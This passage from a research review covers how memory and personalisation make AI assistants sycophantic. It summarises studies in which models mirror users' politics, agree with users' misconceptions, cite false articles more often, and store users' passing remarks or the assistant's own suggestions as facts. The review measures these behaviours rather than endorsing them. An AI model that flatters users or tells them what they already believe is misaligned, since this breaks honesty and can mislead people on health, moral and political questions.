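| Neutral chatbot | 15.6% | 34.8% | 0.00 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 42.9% | 51.7% | 0.27 |
| Opposing chatbot | 12.3% | 15.6% | 0.08 |

People asked between three and four questions each, so the lean was about half a question per person with the neutral chatbot and about one and a half with the agreeing chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write more expressively to a chatbot than to a search box, so more of their opinions come through. Some users of the agreeing chatbot may also have accepted its suggestions. One wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. A chatbot's slant can shape a user's questions this way, and those questions then lead to more slanted answers.

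The difference between conventional search and the neutral chatbot is probably smaller than it looks, because people who used the search page could still be selective when choosing which articles to open. They opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't, so about 58 percent agreed with them. Excluding neutral answers, chatbot users spent about 60 percent of their reading time on answers that agreed with them.

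The effects on belief were also limited. Attitudes and essays were about the same after using the neutral chatbot as after conventional search, although the chatbot's users afterwards distinguished more sharply between a new article that agreed with them and one that didn't. The agreeing chatbot moved attitudes by about a quarter of a point, and the difference from the neutral one was marginally significant. That comparison is also weaker than it appears because the researchers reused the neutral group from the first experiment instead of assigning people to all three chatbots at the same time.

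People didn't rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased toward their own views than the neutral one, so they may not notice when an assistant with memory begins to favour their side. The opposing chatbot seems to have made essays more balanced, but it didn't significantly change the questions people asked, so hearing the other side once may not lead them to ask for it again.

### Politics in the assistant's memory

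Sharma and colleagues deliberately gave people a chatbot that agreed with them, but an assistant that remembers a user's politics might start doing so unintentionally. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this on new ChatGPT accounts. They gave one account typical Republican views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, and another typical Democratic views, without naming a party. They used a third account, with memory off, to collect neutral answers and to run a second version of each persona, with the same views entered as custom instructions.

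The researchers then asked eight questions in separate chats. The news stories that ChatGPT chose showed no relation to the user's politics, but its advice did. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended better education to the neutral account and to both accounts with political memories. For the Republican persona, it presented education as a way to unite people around national history and values, while for the Democratic persona it stressed democracy, a competitive economy and social mobility. With custom instructions, the Republican persona was also told to secure the border, and got the same recommendation when the researchers asked how to improve the world.

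Chance may explain some of these contrasts, because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the researchers collected only one answer per version for most questions. They also measured what share of the distinct words in two answers appeared in both. On average, the Republican persona's answers with memory and its answers with custom instructions had 23 percent of their words in common, while the Republican and Democratic personas' answers with memory had 24 percent in common. By this crude measure, switching the method changed the wording about as much as switching the party did.

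Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also had trouble creating the Republican memory. ChatGPT responded to 20 messages against diversity programmes with counterarguments and saved nothing until the researchers explicitly told it to remember the view. It saved the Democratic persona's support for the same programmes after one message. Two users with equally strong opinions could therefore end up with very different profiles.

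Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used repeated trials to separate the effect of memory from chance. Hagar tested search agents, which are language models that can run searches and open pages, with five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every agent received the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, plus one article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar varied only the memory, a sentence or two placed before the question, and ran 3,000 trials on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

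Hagar scored political balance using the first three sources cited, subtracting the number of left-leaning sources from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number of sources. The score runs from −1 to 1.

| What the memory stated about the user | What Hagar measured | Change from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a particular publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +33 to +39 percentage points |
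| Is a Republican | Political balance | 0.125 to the right |
| Is a Democrat | Political balance | 0.035 to the left, not significant |
| Is a college professor or a real estate broker | Political balance | No significant change |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | Political balance | 0.123 to the right |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | False or conspiratorial article cited | +6.3 percentage points |

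A shift of 0.125 is like swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one answer out of five. The agents didn't appear to choose sources to match the usual politics of an occupation, although American professors lean strongly Democratic and real estate brokers lean Republican. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the content of the memory mattered, not just its presence.

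The increase in citations of false or conspiratorial articles came mainly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 24 percent of answers without memory and in 54 percent with the memory about distrust. The three OpenAI models never cited them. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it, and the most helpful answer to a user with a theory about election fraud may be one that names such an article and explains what is wrong with it.

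The rightward shifts are equally hard to judge, because all six models favoured left-leaning sources without memory. GPT-6.1 Sol's score was −0.36, and a memory that the user was a Republican moved it about 0.24 to the right, closer to an even balance. This user may therefore have seen a more even range of sources, whereas a filter bubble would narrow the range. Preferred publishers are also partly a matter of taste, but a user who likes a newspaper hasn't asked for it to dominate an answer about election fraud.

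Hagar measured a level effect under conditions that made one easier to find, because the remark was always present and next to the question. Each trial was a new session with a fixed memory, so the audit couldn't detect drift. It also covered citations but not the wording of the answers, where the kind of perspective sycophancy that Jain and colleagues measured with real users would appear.

### How far the comparison with feeds goes

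Hagar's chatbot test is the closest to the older research, because its agents chose from a fixed set of articles. Earlier audits found that ordinary search engines personalised their results relatively little, but Hagar concludes that agents are more like personalised social media. Two lessons from the older research also apply to assistants. Narrow exposure isn't evidence of changed beliefs, and any test over time needs to compare what a person saw with what the same person would have seen without personalisation.

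Other findings depend on feeds selecting items that already exist. Levy found no evidence that Facebook showed conservatives the more conservative posts from a given outlet, and a *New York Times* article reads the same for everyone who opens it. An assistant writes its answer for one user and can slant it within a single topic, as ChatGPT did with education. It could tell one migraine patient that a trial "found little benefit" and another that the same trial "didn't rule out a benefit". Most filter-bubble studies count sources or topics, which would miss this difference.

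Of the findings about feeds, the small effects on belief are the least safe to apply to assistants. Most of a Facebook feed has nothing to do with politics, and people scroll past much of it, whereas someone who asks about migraine treatments wants an answer and may act on it. Opinions about national politics are also tied to party loyalty, which a belief about a supplement usually isn't. The conspiracy-theory experiments of Costello and colleagues suggest that conversation can be far more persuasive than a feed. Their chatbots were instructed to argue, so an assistant that simply agrees with a user may have less effect, but the weak effects of feeds are still little reassurance about assistants.

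YouTube's quick forgetting may not apply to AI assistants either. Its suggestions changed because the bots began watching different videos, and nobody had to correct a record. A saved sentence such as "distrusts mainstream media" can stay in an assistant's memory until the system revises it or the user deletes it. However, the user can read that sentence, while few people could work out what a video site has inferred about them.

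Users can also question an assistant, which they can't do with a feed. The migraine user could ask for the best evidence against the supplement and get it in seconds, so an assistant's bubble should be easier to leave. Participants in the study by Sharma and colleagues could do the same, but their questions still leaned toward what they already believed. Levy's participants did visit opposing news sites once the stories appeared in their feeds. People may be more willing to read contrary evidence than to ask for it. If so, it matters a great deal whether the assistant brings up that evidence unprompted.

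## Tests comparing assistants with and without user context

An assistant that leaves out contrary evidence may do so whether or not it remembers the user. To find out whether memory is responsible, researchers ask a model the same question with and without information about the user, then compare the answers. Most of these tests need few human participants, so they can cover many more models and questions than experiments with people can. Results range from no detectable effect of memory to failure on nearly every question, and much of that variation comes from how researchers choose the questions and score the answers.

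### Two weeks of real chats

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, 38 American college students spent two weeks using a website that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini for anything they would normally ask a chatbot. They made about 90 queries each, on subjects from coursework to car repairs, and the average history was about 34,000 tokens long.

The researchers then gave five models the ten Reddit conflicts, in which the community had blamed the person asking. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" and limited the reply to 75 words. The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, with a memory profile condensed from that history, or with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length. GPT-4o judged whether each reply suggested any fault. On a sample of 300 replies, it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5 percent of the time.

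| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with student's chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile had a much larger effect than the chats it summarises on three of the five models, even though it contains less information. One likely reason is that the profile came with a prompt to personalise the reply. The 45-point rise for Gemini was therefore the combined effect of the profile and the prompt, and it might be smaller in a product that inserted the same profile with different instructions.

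Conversations that contained nothing about the student, only factual questions and writing tasks, also made some models more sycophantic, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Subtracting this effect from that of the student's own chats leaves nothing for GPT 4.1 Mini, about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Llama. Much of the apparent effect of a long history may therefore come from its length. The Llama figures are less reliable because some contexts made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude 38 percent of the students' histories.

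Political mirroring, by contrast, varied with how accurately the models inferred a student's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained possible policies on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chat history, and the student rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. The history alone made no significant difference. The models also guessed each student's politics from the chats, and the students rated how accurate the guesses were. When a student rated the guess very accurate, the history brought explanations closer to the student's views by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with cases where the model could infer nothing.

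The link makes sense because a model can't mirror a political view it hasn't detected. But the same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so some of the link may come from students who gave high ratings to everything. The result also suggests that the two forms of sycophancy need different information. A model can tell any user that they did nothing wrong, but it needs some indication of a user's politics to slant an explanation their way.

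### Profiles, retrieved chats and where they sit

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with and without a user profile and, separately, with and without retrieved past conversations. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. The conversations were synthetic and related to the question, but contained nothing needed to answer it. A judge model scored how far each reply leaned toward the user. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean a stronger lean.

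| Model | No context | Profile | Retrieved chats | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 20.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 52.1 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.4 |

Profiles had a larger effect than retrieved chats in most models. In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, retrieved chats had little effect alone and slightly weakened the profile's effect, but in GPT-5.4-mini the two together were far worse than either alone. When the researchers reversed the user's preference in the profile, 94.8 percent of the replies switched sides, which shows that the models were using what the profile stated.

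Wang and colleagues also took a measurement that may be more informative, since a reply that leans toward a user's preferences isn't necessarily bad. For 100 advice questions, they listed the options that would be useful to a particular user and counted how many appeared in the reply. GPT-5.4 included 87 percent of them without context but only 34 percent with the profile. Tailoring can't easily justify these omissions, because the missing options were useful to that same user. For example, the reply to the migraine user might omit a suitable drug just because the profile mentions supplements.

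Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, addressed the problem of warranted agreement more directly. Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages written for fictional users. Each message makes a claim that the researchers labeled in advance as false, contested or impossible to verify. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that should be challenged. The researchers tested 14 models and varied what came before the message.

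| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 points |
| A different user's profile | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| 32,000 tokens including personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| The user's profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| The user's profile, then the user's conversation | +3.53 points |

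The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Long technical text slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, unlike the unrelated conversations in the student experiment. Personal conversations increased it even when they came from a different fictional user, so a personal tone may be enough to make a model more accommodating.

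The profile also had less effect when 32,000 tokens separated it from the question. If the same is true of commercial assistants that place a profile at the start of each conversation, its influence would be strongest on the first question and weaken as the conversation grew. Someone who opens a new chat for every question would get the full effect each time.

### A benchmark built from failures

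In *PersistBench* (2026), Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues tested 18 models and found a median sycophancy failure rate of 97.8 percent. The researchers deliberately searched for cases that cause failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often assistants with memory flatter their users in ordinary use.

The search began with a neutral question and a few memories about a user, all written by a language model. It then produced variations by altering a memory, strengthening a belief or rewording the question. Three other models answered each version, and the search focused on the versions that most reliably made them fail. The researchers checked the best candidates on three further models, added irrelevant memories to make the cases more realistic, and had people review every case. The final set has 200 sycophancy cases.

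If a stored belief swayed a model on seven of every 100 ordinary questions, the model would fail every question in a test that kept only those seven. Researchers can use such a test to find weaknesses and compare models, but not to estimate how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

The scoring also raises the failure rate. Each model answers every case three times and fails the case if any reply scores 3 or more on a five-point scale of inappropriate memory influence. GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed 36 percent of cases on one attempt and 59 percent over three. Counting the worst reply is reasonable when a single bad answer could do harm. But most models already fail close to 100 percent of cases, which leaves little room to detect a further increase and makes the test a poor measure of drift.

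Pulipaka and colleagues also ran the 200 cases on five models with no memories in the input, and the average failure rate fell to about 30 percent. The judge still had access to the memories, so it might have marked a reply as sycophantic because it happened to agree with a belief that was never given to the model. The 30 percent may therefore reflect both general agreeableness and coincidence. But the judge worked the same way in both conditions, so the large drop is good evidence that the memories caused most of the failures.

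In another control, the researchers paired each question with the memories from a different case. On a sample of 50 sycophancy cases, failure rates fell from 59–100 percent to 6–42 percent. As in Hagar's test with the memory about a houseplant, the effect depended on the memory being relevant to the question.

That is a problem for systems that try to filter memories by relevance. The researchers tested a filter that inserted only memories whose wording matched the question closely enough. Raising the required match from 0 to 60 percent cut sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 percent. But the strictest filter came close to switching memory off, and the models failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97 percent of cases, up from 20 percent.

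### When memory should count

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has separate tasks for cases where a model should ignore a memory and cases where it should use one. In the first kind, the memory is irrelevant to a factual question, applies only to a different situation, or conflicts with better evidence. For example, a model shouldn't rank a user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. In the second kind, the model should personalise its answer or notice that a newer preference has replaced an old one.

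On the factual questions, the researchers compared seven memory systems against a baseline without memory. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it followed the memory when it shouldn't have.

| Model | Memory | Correct answers | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 49% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | Seven systems | 26–36% | 44–65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 74% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Seven systems | 56–63% | 32–43% |

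In roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, the models gave the answer that the user's memory would have suggested even without seeing that memory, so some of those answers must be ordinary mistakes. But every memory system made both models less accurate and more likely to give the answer the memory suggested.

Retrieving a user's updated preference didn't always lead to a correct answer. With a memory system called A-Mem, Qwen3-8B received both the old and the updated preference in nearly 99 percent of the relevant cases, but it answered only 24 percent of those correctly. The more capable DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 73 percent right on the same task and memory system. For the migraine user, storing "the headaches have returned" beside "the supplement cured my migraines" may help only if the model identifies which statement is current.

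When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the full dialogue, telling it to use memory cautiously raised its accuracy on conflicts between memory and evidence by 31.6 points. But the same instruction lowered its score on legitimate personalisation by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy with every system tested, so a user who challenges an answer this way may get a worse one.

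More selective approaches look better. Sharma, Dlugosz and Zhou (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, found that keeping, rewriting or dropping each memory individually preserved substantially more accuracy on this benchmark than removing all memory. However, *Memadapter* (2026) argues that filters which look for biased or false memories miss part of the problem, because a memory can be correct and relevant and still lead to sycophancy. "The user took a supplement in March and felt better" is true and belongs in an answer about migraines. The fault would lie in how much weight the model gave it. (What the system stores in the first place also matters, as *Recalling Too Well* (2026) and *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) investigate.)

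### Advice and debate

Stored opinions give a model something specific to agree with, but a model's replies may also change when it has only a description of who the user is. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested this by giving nine models short descriptions of fictional users, with randomly chosen traits such as age, education and personality. Another model compared pairs of replies, one written with the description and one without, so a result of 50 percent means the description made no difference.

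| Task | What the judge compared | Pairs in which the personalised reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Reddit conflicts | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Reddit conflicts | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

Personalised replies were warmer in both kinds of advice. When users asked for personal advice, the models were also more likely to question how users had described the problem, but in debates the models conceded more. Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role, arguing that a model acting as an adviser uses information about the user to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a peer uses it to get along with the user.

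That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't put the same question to the model in both roles. The tasks also differed in that the model had already taken a position in the debates, and the user strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with it, while the people seeking advice hadn't argued with the model. A migraine conversation might also begin as advice and become a debate once the user starts defending the supplement.

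The descriptions themselves seem to have caused the change. In a check on one model, Qwen3 235B, neutral text had no significant effect on its openness in debates, while demographic details alone had a large effect. On factual questions, information about the user didn't systematically increase sycophancy.

### Where the tendency begins

Personalisation can only bring out a tendency the model already has. A common explanation for the tendency to flatter is that companies train models on people's choices between replies, and people choose the flattering ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three large collections of such choices. The preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but a tie was the most common result in all three.

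People often preferred agreement most when it was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, preferences differed sharply between datasets. Voters in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How a company collects its preference data may therefore matter more than a general human taste for flattery.

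Companies also train models with AI judges that follow written criteria, and these criteria can accidentally reward agreement. The researchers chose 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, versions of a small Llama model trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for versions trained to promote the opposite values. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps.

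The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can teach a model to agree, but not how often this has happened in commercial training. The seven-point effect of a profile also does not prove that personalisation matters more than training, because the training experiment used one small model and the preference data measure people's choices rather than a model's behaviour.

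### Why the results differ

Two of these studies used the same Reddit forum but got different results. Jain and colleagues found that profiles raised agreement by 16 to 45 points in three of the models they tested, but Kelley and Riedl found that user descriptions made no consistent difference to how models assigned blame. The results probably differ because of what the models received. Jain and colleagues used profiles from students' real chats and prompted the models to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl used random fictional descriptions and gave no instructions. The two studies also used mostly different models. The judges are unlikely to explain the difference. Kelley and Riedl's judge compared two replies side by side, so it should have detected even a slight softening of criticism, whereas the judge in the student experiment accepted any hint of fault as enough.

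The scores also measure different things. When a judge compares pairs of replies, a score of 70 percent means that the personalised reply was more open in 70 out of 100 pairs, though the difference within each pair could be tiny. That score can't be compared with a 45-point rise in the share of replies that find no fault with the user.

Results depend just as much on what a test counts as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did very badly with a profile in the test by Wang and colleagues, while a profile hardly affected the larger Claude 4.6 Opus on SycoDrift. The models may simply differ, but the two tests also use different standards. A model that tailors its replies heavily and still corrects false claims would score badly on the test by Wang and colleagues and well on SycoDrift.

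The results depend on the control condition too. Removing a user's profile may also remove an instruction to personalise and a good deal of text, so the comparison can't show which of these changes mattered. Substituting another user's profile is a stricter test of whether a model is responding to the particular user, because it keeps the format and roughly the length, and changes only whether the details fit them.

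User context still affects some newer models. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with the students' profiles, but GPT-5.2 failed more than half of the sycophancy cases in PersistBench, and a profile cut GPT-5.4's score from 76 to 10. In Hagar's search tests later in 2026, a short memory could change which sources GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 cited.

### How much history

Nearly all of these comparisons can show whether history affects an assistant's responses, but not whether the effect grows as history accumulates, because they don't vary the history's length. The students' histories ranged from about 4,400 to 116,000 tokens, but the students determined those lengths themselves, and heavy users may differ from light ones in other ways. Jain and colleagues expect longer use to produce stronger mirroring, but their experiment didn't test this. SycoDrift tests only two conditions, no prior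 conversation and 32,000 tokens of it.

Kelley and Riedl had one copy of Qwen3 235B defend a position over ten rounds while another copy challenged it. The defender became more likely to give in as the rounds went on. Giving it a description of its opponent didn't significantly change this, but it gave in more often when rebuttals drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience. The experiment tested sustained pressure within one conversation, which is different from a user mentioning a supplement now and then over several months.

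Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the length of context most deliberately, in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their positions on moral, safety or political questions, had them discuss or read something, and then asked again. A model's "belief" here means the answer it states. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its answers about moral dilemmas and safety, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 percent. Reading long texts had less effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers to political questions afterward, and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent. Models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the added text may not have caused some of these changes.

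When Geng and colleagues varied the length of one-sided persuasion from two rounds to ten, the models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off. Their choices of action, such as which tool to use for a task, kept shifting throughout the conversation. The researchers also varied how much text the models read, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. With progressive texts, a shift usually appeared early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the shift, which suggests that a text's general outlook can influence answers on subjects it barely mentions.

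These patterns affect when a test of memory should measure agreement. If stored opinions work like persuasion, most of the rise in agreement might come in the first few sessions, and a study that first measured it at session six would find it high but steady. If they work like the conservative texts, agreement could keep rising for much longer.

Neither comparison is close, however, because the models received the whole debate or text, while a memory system selects and condenses information. The migraine user's profile might be as short after 12 sessions as after two, even if "has tried a supplement" had become "relies on supplements". Adding more text to a model's input wouldn't reproduce that change.

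## Tests of what gets written into memory

The change from "has tried" to "relies on" would happen while the system was writing or revising its memory, and tests that supply ready-made memories skip that stage. Suppose the migraine user said in March, "I think this supplement might be helping." If the system stores "the supplement helps with migraines," it leaves out that this was the user's own impression and that the user was unsure.

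### From opinion to fact

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, on conversations in which someone mentioned that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted. In all ten cases, both products rewrote the remark as a plain statement that Alice had an administrator's access rights. A store that kept each message word for word never did.

Kwon then gave five models different wordings of the false claim and had them approve or refuse Alice's requests. When told "Alice's clearance is admin", the models approved every request an administrator would be allowed. Naming the source, as in "a user states", made almost no difference to four of the five models. Adding "probably" cut approvals by about half or more in every model, and to zero in two of them, although most models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion. A memory that records who made a claim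 may therefore still mislead a model if it leaves out their "I think". But these models had no other information about Alice's clearance, whereas a model that reads a note about a supplement also has medical knowledge from its training.

A different problem occurs when a memory system loses the source of a claim. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user made it, and in the other it came from somewhere else, such as an outside document or the assistant itself, and the user never adopted it. They ran the conversations through seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products, on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims that didn't come from the user entered memory as established facts or as the user's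 own preferences and decisions. The remaining combination saved none of these claims. On average, the systems saved 26 percent of them and overstated the authority of about two-thirds of those they saved.

Claims that come from the assistant matter most for the loop between assistant and user. If the assistant suggests taking the supplement for another month and the system stores "plans to take the supplement for another month", the assistant may defer in its next answer to an opinion it supplied. The user would seem to have become more committed without having said anything. But Zhan and colleagues treat whatever a user states directly as authoritative, so their results don't show what happens to a user's own mistaken opinions.

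### Misconceptions that survive correction

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal and colleagues at the company Writer tested mistaken opinions. Their benchmark, MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests), starts from existing multiple-choice questions: 198 on graduate-level science, 200 on medicine and 200 moral dilemmas with two options each. The dilemmas come from a collection that excludes controversial norms, so each has a widely accepted answer.

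For each question, a language model generates a user with a plausible misconception that leads to one particular wrong answer. Two copies of a model then play the user and the assistant in a conversation of up to four messages each. The user asserts the misconception and sticks to it, while the assistant politely corrects it. Most human raters found 76 percent of the sampled moral conversations and 90 percent of the science ones at least partly realistic, compared with 94 percent of real chats.

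The model under test then answers the original question in five conditions. It sees the question alone, the question after the full conversation, or the question with the memories that Mem0, MemOS or Zep, three commercial memory systems, extracted from that conversation. The score counts only questions that the model got right on its own:

sycophancy = (right alone, but gives the user's wrong answer in this condition) / (right alone)

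GPT-5.2 got about 190 of the 200 moral questions right on its own. It switched to the user's answer on about 11 of these after reading the full conversation, and on about 78 when it had Mem0's memories instead.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral: correct | Moral: sycophancy | Science and medicine: correct | Science and medicine: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 94.8% | 1.0% | 87.9% | 1.3% |
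| Full conversation | 89.7% | 5.7% | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Mem0 memories | 55.7% | 41.2% | 85.7% | 3.5% |
| MemOS memories | 62.3% | 34.3% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| Zep memories | 78.6% | 18.1% | 85.7% | 3.7% |

(The first row isn't zero because the model sometimes answers differently when asked again.)

All five models that Bensal and colleagues tested showed the same pattern on the moral questions. With Mem0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6 to 40.2 percent and Kimi K2.5 from 16.2 to 69.8 percent.

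On science and medicine, memory raised GPT-5.2's rate by less than three points, and for MemOS the increase was significant on only one of two tests. But memory also changed which wrong answers GPT-5.2 gave. With four options, about a third of random errors would match the user's misconception. When GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer after the full conversation, it switched to the user's misconception roughly 38 percent of the time, which is close to chance. With Mem0, it did so roughly 69 percent of the time.

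Models may resist a user's mistaken beliefs about science because they can reliably answer many scientific questions. A moral belief also looks more like a personal preference, which an assistant with memory is supposed to respect.

In one moral question, a mother thinks she smells something from her baby's diaper while loading the baby into the car. Mem0 had stored that the user was a busy mother who thought a change could wait if the baby wasn't upset, and with that memory the model switched to the wrong answer. The memory omits the user's concession during the conversation that prompt changes protect the baby's skin. It still attributes the opinion to the user, so lost attribution can't explain this failure.

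### What extraction leaves out

Bensal and colleagues varied the conversations to see whether the assistant's objections reach the memory at all. These are GPT-5.2's sycophancy rates on the moral questions:

| What happened in the conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed with the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant objected, user persisted | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
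| Assistant objected, user gave in | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had endorsed the misconception or argued against it. Zep also stores some of what the assistant said, which probably explains why its objections had more effect there. A retraction by the user worked with all three systems. An assistant's good arguments against the supplement in March could therefore have no effect on what it remembers in May unless the user had agreed with them.

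Another set of tests separated the content of the memory from the way the system presents it to the model. The researchers gave the model either the full conversation or the extracted memories, and introduced the text as earlier chat, as stored memories, or with minimal explanation. The sycophancy rates on moral questions were:

| Text in the model's input | Presented as earlier chat | Minimal explanation | Presented as memories |
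|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 20.0% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Extracted memories did worse than the full conversation in every column, by 10 to 15 points. Bensal and colleagues conclude that extraction is the main cause. Their figures support it as one cause, but the rate for the full conversation rose by nearly 16 points when the prompt introduced it as memories, so presentation seems to matter about as much. Perhaps a model treats a list of memories as an instruction to personalise, as it may have done with the student profiles in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

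The problem is which parts of the conversation the system keeps, not the loss of detail itself. When the researchers replaced the memories with prose summaries, sycophancy fell to about half its usual level, and shorter summaries did no worse than longer ones.

Memory can also help when the user is right. In conversations where the user held the correct view, memories from Mem0 or MemOS led GPT-5.2 to correct its answers to about 87 percent of the moral questions it had got wrong alone, though this figure is rough because it had made only about ten such mistakes. On science questions, memories from the three systems led it to correct between 38 and 43 percent of its errors, about the same as with the full conversation. A remedy that made models ignore what users believe would also prevent these corrections.

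### Agents that choose what to save

In MIST, the memory system processes every conversation, but some newer assistants decide what to save. Mao, Zhao and colleagues tested two of these, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. Both write notes about the user into files and can also save reusable procedures. The benchmark, PASB, combines 100 claims with four framings and four patterns of delivery to make 1,600 tasks.

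In one task, the user says over five messages that decluttering erases personal history and that people should catalogue and store everything they own. The researchers then delete the conversation but leave the agent's files in place. In a new session, the user asks for a short guide for clients with cluttered rooms and then asks two more questions. Another model judges whether the answers endorse the user's claim, rely on it, present it as fact or exaggerate it. The failure rate is the average of the rates of these four behaviours.

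In the July 2026 version of the study, which tested twelve models, the failure rate was 45.0 percent when the agent had not saved the claim from the first session and 71.9 percent when it had. In an expanded version with sixteen models, the rates were 35.6 and 68.1 percent. When nothing was saved, the second session had no access to the first, so those failures mostly reflect what the model would have answered anyway.

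The agents chose what to save, so the comparison wasn't randomised, and they may have saved claims they were already inclined to accept. Comparing runs of the same task partly deals with this by keeping the claim identical, and the gap was still 28.4 points. A model that readily saves claims may also readily agree with them, but the gap shrank only slightly, to 25.3 points, when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same agent.

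Agents often changed the claim when they saved it. In 38.8 percent of runs they recorded a passing remark as a stable preference, a background fact or a standing procedure. For the migraine user, "I think this might be helping" would become "manages migraines with supplements". In 25.0 percent of runs they left out who had made the claim, so the note would read "the supplement relieves migraines". A note about one supplement and one condition could also influence answers about back pain or a child's fever. In tasks where the second session moved to a different area of life, the failure rate was 43.4 percent with a saved claim and 17.8 percent without one.

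How users framed a claim strongly affected whether an agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74 percent of claims that users presented as notes to remember, but 23 percent of those they presented as opinions. Spreading a claim over several messages hardly changed how often the agents saved it, but raised later failures by up to four points. If this also holds across sessions, a user who keeps mentioning the supplement might get more agreeable answers even if the number of stored notes stays the same.

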